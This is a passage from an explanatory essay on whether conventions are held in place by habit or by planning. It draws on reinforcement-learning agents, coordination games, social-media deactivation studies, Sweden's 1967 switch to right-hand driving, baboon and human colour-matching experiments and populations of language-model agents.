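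The researchers then forced the trained agents to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each puzzle. On harder puzzles, this extra time raised the success rate of the best type of network by about five percentage points, as one would expect if it were using the time to plan. It did not help a simpler network with an ordinary memory. The berry agents also had this ordinary type of memory, which makes it less likely that they were planning. But the comparison is only suggestive, since the berry game is very different from Sokoban.

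Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, so a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same results. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They counted an agent as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them guide its actions.

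To find plans, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's memory. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, find that it was blocked and replace it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate, which suggests that the plan was improving.

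Next, Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plans. They built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then altered its memory, marking squares on the short route as places it would never use and pointing the agent towards the long one. Altering these memories should have made little difference if they were only a by-product of the agent's choices.

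| Change to the last layer's memory | Agent walked the long route | Agent pushed the box along the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Using what the trained probes had found | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Using random probes | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The changes had a weaker effect in the first layer, where the box took the long route in 56% of puzzles, compared with 32% for random probes. Even so, these results are strong evidence that the agent's memory held plans that guided its moves. The evidence that it evaluated those plans is weaker because it comes mainly from examples. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) also describes a planning circuit in a network of this design.

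Sokoban suits planning because the whole board is visible, the result of every move is certain and no other agent interferes. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. A berry agent, by contrast, sees only a small part of a field that 23 other agents keep changing.

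### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

Some agents must learn what their actions lead to, however they are trained. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this for agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals made up of several steps. Suppose that, for every goal with up to $n$ steps, an agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Then its choices reveal the transition probabilities of its world with an error of at most

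$$\left|\hat{T}(s,a,s') - T(s,a,s')\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,T(s,a,s')\left[1-T(s,a,s')\right]}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $T$ is the true probability and $\hat{T}$ the estimate from the agent's choices. If a bridge is clear 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.19 for an agent that can handle 11 steps, and within 0.06 for one that can handle 101.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals that can't both come true. For example, a delivery robot might have to aim for a bridge to be clear on either more than 70 of its next 100 crossings, or 70 or fewer. A competent robot picks the more likely goal. By changing the 70 and seeing where the robot's choice switches, an observer can estimate how often the bridge is clear. The researchers also tested a version of the method in a random world with 20 situations and five actions. It recovered the probabilities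 with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

Richens and colleagues also proved that this does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can make perfect choices that reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Their main theorem assumes that the agent sees its whole world and that the world's rules stay fixed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world.

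The theorem does not cover the berry agents, mainly because each had one fixed goal, collecting its own rewards, and never had to pursue another on request. Each agent's environment also kept changing as the others learned. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think the agents had a model. Even if they had one, that would not prove that they planned, because, as Richens and colleagues point out, a policy can encode a model without using it to plan.

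Researchers could use Bush and colleagues' method to look for planning in the berry agents. They could train probes to predict from an agent's memory which colour it will plant later in the episode, then alter that memory and see whether the planting changes. If the agents did plan, Köster and colleagues would still have shown that model-free training can produce a convention, but not that habit was enough to maintain it.

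## When a group keeps to a convention, is habit what holds it there?

Besides simulating how conventions form, Köster and colleagues gave a reason to think that many human conventions are like habits. Groups are slow to change these conventions, which the paper describes as "insensitive to rapid revaluations". The paper's examples include Hume's rowers in a changed wind, the rehearsing jazz band, and a dominant social media app that people keep using when it fills up with advertisements, even if there are alternatives.

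In this argument, a group that keeps to a convention is like a well-trained rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value. But the rat can stop on its own, whereas a driver who switches to the other side of the road alone will meet oncoming traffic. She may therefore keep to her side because she has thought about what would happen, rather than out of habit.

### When the other side pays more

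After three successful mornings, the two drivers who settled on the left by chance each value left at 0.875 and right, which has never earned a reward, at 0. If the left side of the road then falls into disrepair, each driver gets only 0.2 when both keep left and 1 when both keep right. A mismatch still gives each of them 0.

With a learning rate of 0.5, a model-free driver's value for left falls to 0.54 after one morning and 0.37 after two. After $n$ mornings it is

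$$Q_n = 0.2 + 0.675 \times 0.5^n$$

The value of left approaches 0.2 but never falls to 0, so left always looks better than the untried right. The drivers can switch only if both happen to try the right on the same morning. If each has a 5% chance of trying it on any morning, this will happen about once in 400 mornings. One such morning would be enough, because the value of right would jump to 0.5 for both of them. If only one driver tries the right, she gets 0, and the value of right doesn't rise for her.

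A planner knows the new payoffs and considers what the other driver will do. If she is sure he will keep left, she gets 0.2 by keeping left and 0 by keeping right, so she stays on the left too. If she thinks he will keep left with probability $p$, she should move to the right only if $1-p > 0.2p$, that is, if $p < 5/6$. After years of meeting him on the left, she could reasonably put $p$ above 5/6. Two planners can therefore keep using the left indefinitely, even though both know the right is better.

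Planners, unlike model-free drivers, can switch soon after hearing about new payoffs. If each knows that the other has also heard, each may think there is more than a one in six chance that the other will move, and both may move the next day. A group that switches quickly is therefore probably planning, or following someone who is. Staying put is much weaker evidence that a group is model-free. Suppose every model-free pair would stay on the left, and so would nine in ten pairs of planners. Seeing a pair stay then multiplies the odds that they are model-free by only 10/9.

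This kind of persistence also doesn't fit the definition of a habit, which requires a response to continue when its outcome is no longer wanted. The drivers get less from driving on the left than they used to, but 0.2 is still the most that either can get while the other stays there, so neither is acting against her current goals. The same is true of the berry agents that preferred red but left a yellow field yellow.

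The rowers have a different problem. When the wind changes, two planners may not know which stroke would suit it, and even if told, they might need practice to row it together. They would have to experiment, as model-free learners would. A band with a new member has to rehearse for the same reason. These groups are slow to adapt because they lack knowledge or skill, which can happen with or without habit.

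### Telling one driver what the other will do

To separate habit from a sensible reluctance to abandon a convention alone, an experimenter has to change what a person expects others to do without giving her any new driving experience. For example, the experimenter could credibly tell one driver that the other will keep right from tomorrow.

| What guides her choice | The next morning | After that |
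|---|---|---|
| Planning | She keeps right and gets 1 | She stays on the right |
| Cached values | She keeps left and gets 0 | Her value for left halves each morning but stays above 0, so she moves only after trying the right by chance |
| Strengthened repetition | She keeps left and gets 0 | She keeps left until some other process makes her act differently |

If the driver with cached values has a 5% chance of trying the right side each morning, she will take 20 mornings on average to try it. The planner switches to the right before she has ever been rewarded for driving there. This is the social counterpart of devaluing a rat's food away from the lever.

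The unequal payoffs help the experimenter because a planner will move to the right if she thinks the chance of meeting the other driver there is above one in six. In the original game, where the two sides paid the same, that chance would have to be above one half, so a planner who only half trusted the message might stay on the left. The experimenter should still ask her what she expects the other driver to do, because otherwise someone who didn't believe the message would look the same as someone acting from habit.

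The message should also be of an unfamiliar kind. Drivers have years of experience obeying road signs, so a model-free learner could have learned to keep right whenever it sees a sign for it. A better message would be a new fact from which the driver has to work out what to do, such as that a fallen tree has closed the other driver's left-hand lane.

A driver who moves at once may still be overriding a habit of keeping left. Hardwick and colleagues found that time pressure can bring out a practised response, so an experimenter could give the message to two groups and hurry one of them. If the hurried drivers kept left more often than in a control condition without the earlier practice, this would suggest that they had a habit as well as a plan.

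The test would also separate conventions from behaviour that people merely have in common. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, call brushing one's teeth each morning a shared habit. Hearing that the neighbours had stopped brushing would give nobody a reason to stop. Conventions, by contrast, depend on people's expectations of each other. The paper also notes that people may adopt a behaviour that goes against the current norm if they learn that it is becoming more common. Someone who learned only from her own rewards would have no reason to respond to a trend until she had met enough people who were following it.

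### Why do people stay on an app they dislike?

In the social media example, changing sides means closing an account. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and designed the payments so that students did best by answering honestly. The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

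| Who deactivates for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user, after other participating students at the same college have been offered money to do so | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participating students at the college, including the user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave, including themselves. Yet most of these people would have left alone only if they were paid. They resemble the drivers on the worn-out side of the road, and their answers can be explained without habit. They also asked for less money to leave when they imagined others leaving, before they had any experience of a quieter app.

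But the comparison with the drivers is imperfect. The averages allow us to work out roughly what each situation is worth to a TikTok user, if we count a campus without TikTok as 0 and treat the participating students as if they were everyone:

| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| **She uses TikTok** | −$24 | $39 |
| **She has left** | −$79 | $0 |

The −$79 is the $55 cost of leaving alone plus the $24 she loses because TikTok exists. On these figures, she does better by using TikTok whatever the others do. In a coordination game, by contrast, a driver who learns that the other driver will keep right wants to keep right too. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that social media may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. If so, getting everyone to leave at once would not solve the problem, because people would want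 to come back.

Users differed in ways the averages don't show. The share of TikTok users who needed any payment to leave fell from 92% when they would be leaving alone to about 72% when others had been asked to leave too. For Instagram, it fell from 86% to 69%. So roughly a fifth of TikTok users and a sixth of Instagram users had reason to stay only because others stayed. Using the app is a convention for them in the sense used here, while for most other users it is better described as a trap.

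These numbers are somewhat uncertain. The researchers would have run the campus-wide deactivation only if they had recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and they never recruited that many. On average, Instagram participants thought the researchers had a 45% chance of succeeding. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey were willing to take part in a deactivation study, so the rest may have valued the apps more.

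The threat of a TikTok ban allowed a study closer to the test with the two drivers. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 in January 2025, days before a national ban was due to start. Each person said how much money they would need to give up one other app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat), once assuming that they alone had left TikTok and once assuming that the ban had removed everyone.

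The share of people who valued the other app more under the ban exceeded the share who valued it less by 25 percentage points for Instagram and about 16 for both YouTube and Snapchat. Snapchat, which people mainly use for messages, hardly gained when people imagined leaving TikTok by themselves. People were evidently working out where their friends and favourite video makers would go before anyone had moved, as a planner would. The study shows that people can reason this way when a researcher asks them to, but not that such reasoning guides them when they pick up their phones.

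Habit more plausibly explains how much people use an app than why they keep an account. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour its members cut from their use. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

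About a third of the reduction therefore remained at first, and about a fifth remained later. The users' friends had no reason to leave the apps during the experiment, so the effect lasted because something about the individual users had changed, not because everyone else was behaving differently.

Whether it was a habit in the psychologists' sense is less clear. Allcott and colleagues use a standard definition from economics, in which habit formation means that using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow. In their model, a stock of past use $s_t$ changes according to

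$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is current use and $\rho$, which is between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the stock fades. A larger stock makes each further minute more enjoyable or more useful. Someone with a large stock may open Instagram because she expects to enjoy it, which is a goal-directed action. A devaluation test would freeze her feed so that nothing new could appear, tell her so, and count how often she still opened it.

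Allcott and colleagues also gave some participants a tool for limiting their own screen time. It reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, though nobody paid them to set limits. The researchers estimate that without self-control problems, people would use these apps 31% less. This estimate accounts for extra use today leading to more use later. It shows that people use the apps more than they would choose in advance, which could be due to habit or to temptation. A person who gives in and watches one more video gets an outcome she wants at that moment.

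The two explanations could also reinforce each other. Allcott and colleagues did not model how one person's use affects others, but they point out that if it makes others use the apps more, self-control problems would have a larger effect on the population than on any one person. Heavy use by some people would then give their friends a reason to keep using the apps, even if those friends had no habit.

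### The morning Sweden changed sides

On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. About 83% of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum, although Sweden's neighbours already drove on the right and most Swedish cars had their steering wheels on the left, which suits driving on the right. Parliament approved the switch in 1963, and the government spent the following years preparing the roads and the public.

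Before the morning Sweden switched to driving on the right, no driver could have gained by switching alone, however well she understood the advantages. The government then gave everyone good reason to believe that everyone else would keep right from a particular hour, as the experimenter does for one driver. If drivers had relied only on cached values, most would have kept left that morning and learned from the collisions. Instead, traffic switched sides at once.

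The accident figures fit this. Road deaths fell from about 1,300 in 1966 to under 1,100 in 1967, then rose above 1,200 in 1968. The 1967 total includes eight months of driving on the left, so it doesn't precisely measure the effect of the switch. But if drivers had kept acting on old habits, deaths should have risen that year.

Swedes may still have had a habit of keeping left. The government temporarily lowered speed limits, and drivers were probably more alert than usual, which would have given them time to stop a practised response. Deaths rose in 1968, as one would expect if people relaxed once the new side became familiar. A count of deaths also leaves out harmless slips. Sweden's experience is good evidence that habit did not keep the country on the left before 1967, but weak evidence about how strong individual drivers' habits were.

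### Lewis's habits under rational control

In "Languages and Language" (1975), Lewis replied to critics who said that people follow conventions out of habit and not for reasons. He argued that a person can act for reasons without thinking about them at the time. In his view, a habit is under a person's rational control if conscious reasoning would override it as soon as it stopped serving the person's desires, given their beliefs. Actions that come from such a habit are both habitual and rational.

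This reply explains why the two drivers stay on the left when the payoff is only 0.2. Keeping left serves each driver's ends as long as she believes the other will do the same, so nothing triggers the override. When the experimenter tells her that the other driver is switching sides, the habit no longer serves her ends, and on Lewis's account she should switch immediately too. His habitual driver therefore behaves in the test exactly as a planner does.

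That is a problem if "habit" has its technical meaning, which requires some persistence. Wood and Neal (2007) argue in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* that the learned association behind a habit changes little with a person's current goals or occasional decisions to act differently. A response that always stopped as soon as it was no longer useful would be a goal-directed action that had become quick and effortless.

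Lewis's view is easier to defend if we distinguish having a learned tendency from acting on it. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) argue that habits and goals are separate influences that interact to produce behaviour. A driver may keep her tendency to go left for weeks while her reasoning stops her from acting on it. Her tendency is still a habit, and what Lewis calls rational control is the ability of another process to override it.

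How quickly deliberate control overrides a habit varies. Hardwick and colleagues' volunteers mostly needed only a fraction of a second. The woman who turned towards her office on a Saturday had far longer, but she wasn't paying attention. Nothing overrode her habit when it stopped serving her at that junction, so by Lewis's standard it was not under her rational control, although she would have turned round as soon as she noticed. Lewis's "at once" is therefore too strict for many ordinary habits. A weaker condition, that the person corrects the habit soon after noticing that it no longer serves them, would cover the woman's turn and probably most of what drivers do from habit.

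Some philosophers accept a weaker kind of control. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in Action*, treats habitual action as automatic, involving no deliberation or trying, but holds that people are responsible for it because it is under their control. Someone can be responsible for a wrong turn even if they couldn't have corrected it instantly.

Weakening the condition makes another objection more pressing. *Do We Need Conventions?* (2022) argues that Lewis's account explains nothing interesting about how people speak in normal circumstances. If reasons matter only when something goes wrong, they seem to have no effect on an ordinary day, when habit produces the words. The same could be said of a Swedish driver in 1966, who had probably kept left for years without thinking about it.

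Explaining each act doesn't necessarily explain why the pattern lasts. Habit may account for why a Swedish driver kept left at a given junction without deliberating, but not for why she would have kept left if she had stopped to think, or why she and millions of others switched to the right on the same morning in 1967. Both depend on what each driver expected the others to do.

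## How do animals, people and language models form conventions in experiments?

Swedish drivers switched sides of the road on the same morning because each had good reason to expect the others to switch too. Baboons can't be told about such a plan, so a group of them can only reach a convention by learning from the results of their own choices, by watching each other, or both.

### Baboons and seven colours

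*The experimental emergence of convention in a non-human primate* (Formaux, Paleressompoulle and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with pairs of Guinea baboons at touch screens. Both animals in a pair saw the same two coloured squares, drawn from a set of seven colours, and both got a reward if they touched the same colour. The baboons joined in whenever they liked, and their partners kept changing.

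The group had common rules within about three days, according to *Experiment gives rise to social conventions between baboons* (2021), a statement from CNRS, the French research organisation behind the study. For example, the baboons chose pink over light blue, and yellow over both. The researchers tracked these preferences with Elo ratings, a method from chess. Each colour starts with 1,000 points, and whenever a baboon chooses one colour over another, points move from the rejected colour to the chosen one. The ratings showed that the whole group came to share a ranking of the colours, although each animal played with only one partner at a time.

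At first, the baboons could see each other's screens, and one member of each pair chose before the other, so the second could have copied the first. But the group did almost as well after the researchers put up an opaque partition, and the baboons formed a new convention with new images when they could never see their partner's choices. Even when they could see, they tended to look at their partner before choosing only if the two colours had similar ratings. Formaux and colleagues concluded that conventions can form without imitation, through positive reinforcement (learning from reward) alone.

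Changing partners could spread a preference through the group even if no baboon understood that there was a group. Suppose two baboons happen to match on yellow, so each comes to value yellow a little more. Both then lean towards yellow with their next partners, who are rewarded only when they match that choice. Those partners come to value yellow more too, and take the preference to their own next partners.

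The baboons probably carried a preference for each colour from one pair to the next, because their choices fit a consistent ranking of the colours. Seven colours make 21 pairs, and the group could have solved the task by settling each pair separately, as 21 two-driver games. There are $2^{21}$, or about two million, ways to do this, but only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. If the baboons had settled each pair by chance, they would have produced a ranking about once in 416 attempts.

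Cached values for the colours would explain how such a ranking starts better than how it survives. Once all the baboons agree, every choice brings a reward, so the values of all the colours except the lowest approach the same maximum and the differences between them shrink. Under another rule, a colour grows stronger whenever a baboon chooses it and weaker whenever she passes it over. The top colour's strength then approaches 1, the middle colour's 0.5 and the bottom colour's 0, so the ranking stays clear. The baboons may have formed the convention through reward and kept it partly through repetition, but researchers would have to fit both rules to the baboons' choices to find out.

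The baboons may also have agreed partly because they liked the same colours, much as brightness produced some of the agreement among the berry agents. The team therefore repeated the experiment with black-and-white designs, according to *Baboons can reproduce social conventions to problem solve* (2021), a news agency story. Formaux told the agency that the researchers still did not know how the baboons came to share their ranking.

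### The same game with people

In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) gave the colour task to 40 pairs of students, who kept the same partner throughout. Each pair played 294 trials, which covered every combination of two colours 14 times. The researchers told half of the pairs that they would score when both players chose the same colour, and told the other half only that the score depended on both players' choices. In each half, some pairs could see each other's screens and others could not.

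The researchers counted a pair as having a convention when both players chose the same colour, and each followed the ranking they had built up so far, on more than 80% of trials in a moving window. The pair had to keep this up for at least 42 trials.

| | Told what counted as a success | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that formed a convention | 9 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average number of trials before it emerged | 151 | 70 |

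Instructed pairs were no more likely to form a convention and took about twice as long when they did, although Mohan and Biro had expected the instructions to help. The difference in speed is based on only the 19 pairs that formed a convention; the other 21 never did. It remained after the researchers removed three doubtful cases.

They suggest that people who knew they had to match may have reacted too strongly to each other. Suppose one player chooses blue, the other chooses yellow, and they score nothing. Each works out which colour the other chose, so both switch the next time and miss again. Two model-free drivers with opposite preferences can also keep failing to coordinate, but here the players fail because they reason about each other. Someone who only noticed which colours tended to score would change her preferences gradually, which would make her easier to match.

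The players' accounts of their strategies don't support this explanation. After the session, players described how they had played, and two coders sorted the answers into levels. At level 0, players didn't mention taking their partner's actions into account. At level 1, they responded to their partner but assumed that the partner wasn't responding to them, and at level 2 they assumed that both were responding to each other. Instructed players did not reach significantly higher levels than uninstructed ones, and the levels did not help predict how quickly a convention emerged. These accounts are rough evidence, since some players wrote more than others and all wrote from memory. Mohan and Biro suggest a better test, in which players do not know that they have a partner. If learning from reward alone is the fastest way to form a convention, these players should form one sooner than either of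 the original groups.

When players could see their partner's screen, one could choose and the other could copy. In a second session, the researchers switched which pairs could see. Of the 19 pairs with a convention, 16 kept one. The other three had been able to see at first and lost their convention when the partition went up, apparently because only one player had learned a ranking and the other had been copying. These pairs had also been slower when they could see, taking 2.14 seconds per trial compared with 1.69 for the pairs that kept their convention. So two people can appear to share a convention when only one of them has learned it. Copying would also work badly in a larger group, where two people used to choosing first might meet.

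All the pairs that had formed a convention without seeing each other kept using one when they could have copied their partner instead. The ranking still earned full points and saved them from waiting for each other, so they had a good reason to keep using it even without habit.

The follow-up gives stronger evidence that people had learned something more general than a set of colour preferences. Six to eighteen weeks later, the researchers invited back 21 players from successful pairs and gave each a new partner who had never played. All the pairs received the full instructions and could not see each other's screens. Thirteen pairs formed a convention. They took 121 trials on average, compared with 175 for the six comparable pairs of beginners in the first experiment.

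The experienced players did not pass on their old ranking, however. Before the game, only two of the 21 could reproduce it reasonably well, and the rankings in the new pairs were not significantly related to the old ones. In one pair, the new ranking was almost the reverse of the one the experienced player remembered. These players probably benefited from knowing that a ranking would solve the problem, just as experienced turn-takers in the road game knew to look for a way of alternating. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of experience, because the experienced players all came from pairs that had succeeded before.

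Habits for particular colours should have biased the experienced players towards their old ranking, but they may never have practised enough to form any. Each pair of colours came up 28 times in two sessions. With the learning rate of 0.001 that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig used in their repetition model, 28 identical choices would build only about 3% of full habit strength. The baboons played over several days, so their ranking is more likely to have been a habit, although nobody tested whether it would persist once it stopped earning rewards.

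Neither study devalued an outcome, and the usual way of doing so would reveal little about these conventions because every colour earned the same reward. A baboon that had eaten its fill would probably stay away from the screen, but this would not show why she chose yellow over pink when she did play. The students got a flat 10 dollars per visit, so their points had no cash value to take away.

Experimenters could instead adapt the test proposed for the two drivers, which changes what a player expects of her partner. They would only have to tell a student that her partner had reversed the ranking. A baboon would have to watch, without playing, while another animal repeatedly chose pink over yellow. If she still chose yellow on her first trial with that animal, she might be acting from habit, or she might not have understood that its choices mattered.

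### Matching when each wants something different

In the colour game, no player had a reason to prefer one colour. Moeller, Unakafov and colleagues (2023), in *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies in a transparent decision*, added a conflict. Two people or two rhesus macaques sat on either side of a transparent touchscreen, where each could see the other reach for a red or a blue target. The researchers had already taught each player alone that one colour paid more, and they taught the two members of a pair to prefer different colours. Matching then earned both players a bonus of two units, which gives these payoffs:

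| | B takes red | B takes blue |
|---|---|---|
| **A, who prefers red, takes red** | A gets 4, B gets 3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |
| **A takes blue** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 4 |

A unit was 1.5 euro cents for people and a small drink for the macaques. Nobody explained the payoffs to the people. Ten of the 19 human pairs ended up taking turns between the two colours, five always chose the same player's colour, and four failed to coordinate.

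All nine macaque pairs learned to coordinate, but none took turns. Five pairs settled on one colour, so one animal always got the larger reward. Learning from reward would produce this, because if A keeps taking red, B gets 3 for red and only 2 for blue, and so learns a higher value for red. The other four pairs settled on one side of the screen. The colours appeared on the left or right at random, so two animals that always reached for the same side always matched, and each got its favourite colour about half the time. This was as fair as turn-taking, but each animal only had to repeat one response.

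Turn-taking earned a pair no more in total than always choosing one colour. Among pairs that coordinated, people and macaques earned similar amounts, with medians of 3.44 and 3.29 units per player. Perfect coordination would earn 3.5. People who took turns gave up some of their own reward so that both players would do equally well.

When the researchers questioned people after the game, 14 of the 20 who had taken turns understood how the payoffs worked, compared with one of the other 18. The 14 may have taken turns because they understood the payoffs. But taking turns also shows a player more of the possible payoffs, so they may have understood only afterwards.

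Two macaques did learn to alternate after training with a human partner. When they played together, the pair took whichever colour the faster animal preferred. Each could do this by reaching for its own preferred colour unless the other was already reaching for a different one, when it was better to follow. As in the Battle of the Exes, seeing a partner move can resolve a conflict as it happens. When people took turns, by contrast, they started switches away from their own favourite colour as often as towards it. Following the faster player would not produce such generosity, though a person could also learn that giving way now tends to bring a better reward later.

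### Choosing whom to deal with

None of these experiments measured model-free and model-based learning separately, but psychologists have measured them separately in studying a related question, how people choose whom to deal with. In an online experiment published in 2019, 65 people hired financial advisers, shown as cartoon figures, over 150 rounds. Each round offered one of two pairs of advisers. In both pairs, one adviser always invested in a stock called Axiom and the other in one called Zephyr, and the value of each stock drifted over time.

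Suppose a woman hires the Axiom adviser from the first pair and earns a lot, and then meets the second pair. If she plans, she hires the other Axiom adviser, because she knows that both lead to the same stock. If she learns only the value of each adviser from past rewards, she learns nothing about the second pair from the good result.

People mostly behaved like planners. After a good result, they tended to go back to the same stock whichever pair they met. They were somewhat more likely to do so if they met the same pair again, which is the sign of model-free learning. On the scale from the two-step task, where 1 is pure planning, they averaged 0.83. They may have planned more than people usually do because the researchers had trained them until they knew which adviser chose which stock.

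Past rewards also seemed to affect whom people liked. After the game, participants rated each adviser on a seven-point scale and gave higher ratings to advisers who led to the currently better stock. Participants who relied more on model-free learning also gave higher ratings to advisers who had personally brought good results in the past, even though another adviser led to the same stock. Across the whole group, this second effect was only marginally significant.

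People may therefore return to a familiar partner partly because dealing with that partner was rewarding before. This could help stabilise a convention if people mostly met partners they had already coordinated with. But the advisers were fictional and did not respond to the people who hired them, so there was nothing to coordinate. The researchers did not test whether anyone would keep hiring an adviser after the money lost its value. They also acknowledged that the model-free score might come from another strategy or an unusual understanding of the task, as critics of the two-step task have argued.

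### Language models that agree on a name

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues the text it receives. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; final version in *Science Advances*, 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether groups of such models form conventions. Each group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In every interaction, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both agents' scores went up if the letters matched and down if they didn't.

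Before each choice, the model received a prompt containing the rules and a record of the agent's last five interactions, which listed both players' letters, whether they had matched, and the resulting score. The prompt did not mention a wider group. It asked the model to think step by step and predict a player's next choice, which the researchers used as the agent's move.

Unlike the berry agents, the language model agents played without any change to the model's weights. Their scores were just numbers in the prompt, and only the text changed from one choice to the next. Wang and colleagues' trained network similarly kept adapting through its activity after the researchers had frozen its weights. But the experimenters supplied the language model agents' memory, and each result dropped out of the prompt after five more interactions.

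Every group agreed on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models, where a round gives each agent roughly one turn. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

In a version with only two letters, agents used the same letter again 99.4% of the time after one successful interaction and switched 97.3% of the time after one failure. A group that always followed this rule would never reach a convention. When an agent using M meets one using Q, both switch, and when two agents match, neither does, so the number of agents using each letter never changes. The conventions therefore depended on the agents' occasional departures from this rule and on how they responded to longer histories of interactions.

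These longer histories also introduced a bias. In one of the models, agents were equally likely to choose M or Q at first. After an agent had failed with M and then with Q, it chose M 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. More agents therefore moved towards M, successful interactions using M became more common, and the group usually settled on it. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because tests of single agents without any history had not detected it. In other cases, agents were biased before they had any experience. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A at first, and the groups always settled on it. Like the berry agents that all found the same colour bright, copies of one model can agree partly because they share the same biases.

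Once a group had a convention, it kept to it indefinitely. To test how stable conventions were, the researchers added agents that always used the other letter. The whole group switched if there were enough of these agents; otherwise, the others mostly kept their letter. It took a larger minority to overturn a letter that the collective bias favoured.

This behaviour does not seem to be a habit. Suppose an agent with five successes on M in its record then meets five partners who use Q. Its record no longer contains any success with M, and because its weights have not changed, it has no stored value or strengthened response from the earlier rounds that could outlast the record. A convention lasts in such a group because the agents keep meeting others who follow it, which refreshes their records. The models may still lean towards a letter because of their training, but that leaning existed before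 the game.

It is unclear whether the agents planned. The prompt asked them to predict a move, which encourages them to reason about the other player, and their training data probably included a great deal about games and cooperation. But an agent that used whichever letter had recently worked well could produce much of the same behaviour. An experimenter could use the two drivers' test to distinguish these possibilities, by telling an agent in its prompt that its next partner would use the other letter. The four models date from 2023 and 2024, so stronger models might respond differently.

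## Do conventions begin as plans and settle into habits?

None of the experiments with baboons, students and language models tested whether a convention that people reached by reasoning later became habitual. Köster and colleagues consider this possibility, which they call a consolidation theory, as an alternative to their own account. They accept that people may establish some conventions by planning and then keep to them out of habit, such as which side of the road to drive on, but their own claim concerns conventions that model-free learning produces by itself. They also suggest that planning might allow the more complex coordination needed to overcome the free-rider problem, which stopped their berry agents from filling the field with one colour.

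The consolidation account fits a convention like driving on the right. Drivers can coordinate on the first morning because they understand an announcement, as Swedes did in 1967, but years later, working out at every bend what oncoming drivers will do would waste effort. Evidence that people come to follow a convention quickly and easily is not enough to establish the account, because a habit, by definition, also persists for a time after people stop wanting its outcome.

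### Drivers who stop checking

Köster and colleagues cite a simulation by Joshua Epstein as an example of the account. In the journal version of his paper, Epstein (2001) wrote, "Once a norm is entrenched, we conform thoughtlessly." In the earlier version, *Learning To Be Thoughtless*, Epstein (1999) remarked that when he got into his car that morning, it never crossed his mind to drive on the left. He thought this thoughtlessness useful, because people who had to survey others before every act would get little done, but frightening when the entrenched norm was one of discrimination.

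His model places 190 agents on a ring. Each agent keeps either left or right and has a radius, the number of neighbours on each side that it consults. An agent with a radius of 5 looks at ten others. The program picks agents at random, with 190 picks to a cycle, and each agent it picks first adjusts its radius:

1. It compares the share of right-keepers within its radius with the share within a radius one larger. If they differ by more than 0.05, it widens its radius by one.
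2. Otherwise, it makes the same comparison with a radius one smaller. If those shares are within 0.05 of each other, it narrows its radius by one.
3. If neither condition holds, it keeps its radius.

The agent then adopts the side that most neighbours within its new radius use. When coordinating on either side gives the same payoff, this is the best reply to the behaviour it observes.

Suppose an agent, everyone to its left and its nearest neighbour to the right all keep left, and everyone further to the right keeps right. The agent sees no right-keepers with a radius of 1, one in four with a radius of 2, two in six with 3, and three in eight with 4. If it starts at 1, it widens its radius to 3, because the share of right-keepers rises by 0.25 and then by 0.08. It stops there because a radius of 4 would add only 0.04. An agent in the middle of a long stretch of left-keepers sees the same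 share at every radius and narrows its radius to 1.

Epstein ran the model six times:

| Sides at the start | Chance that an agent picks a side at random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All left, with radii from 1 to 50 | 0 | Every radius shrinks to 1 |
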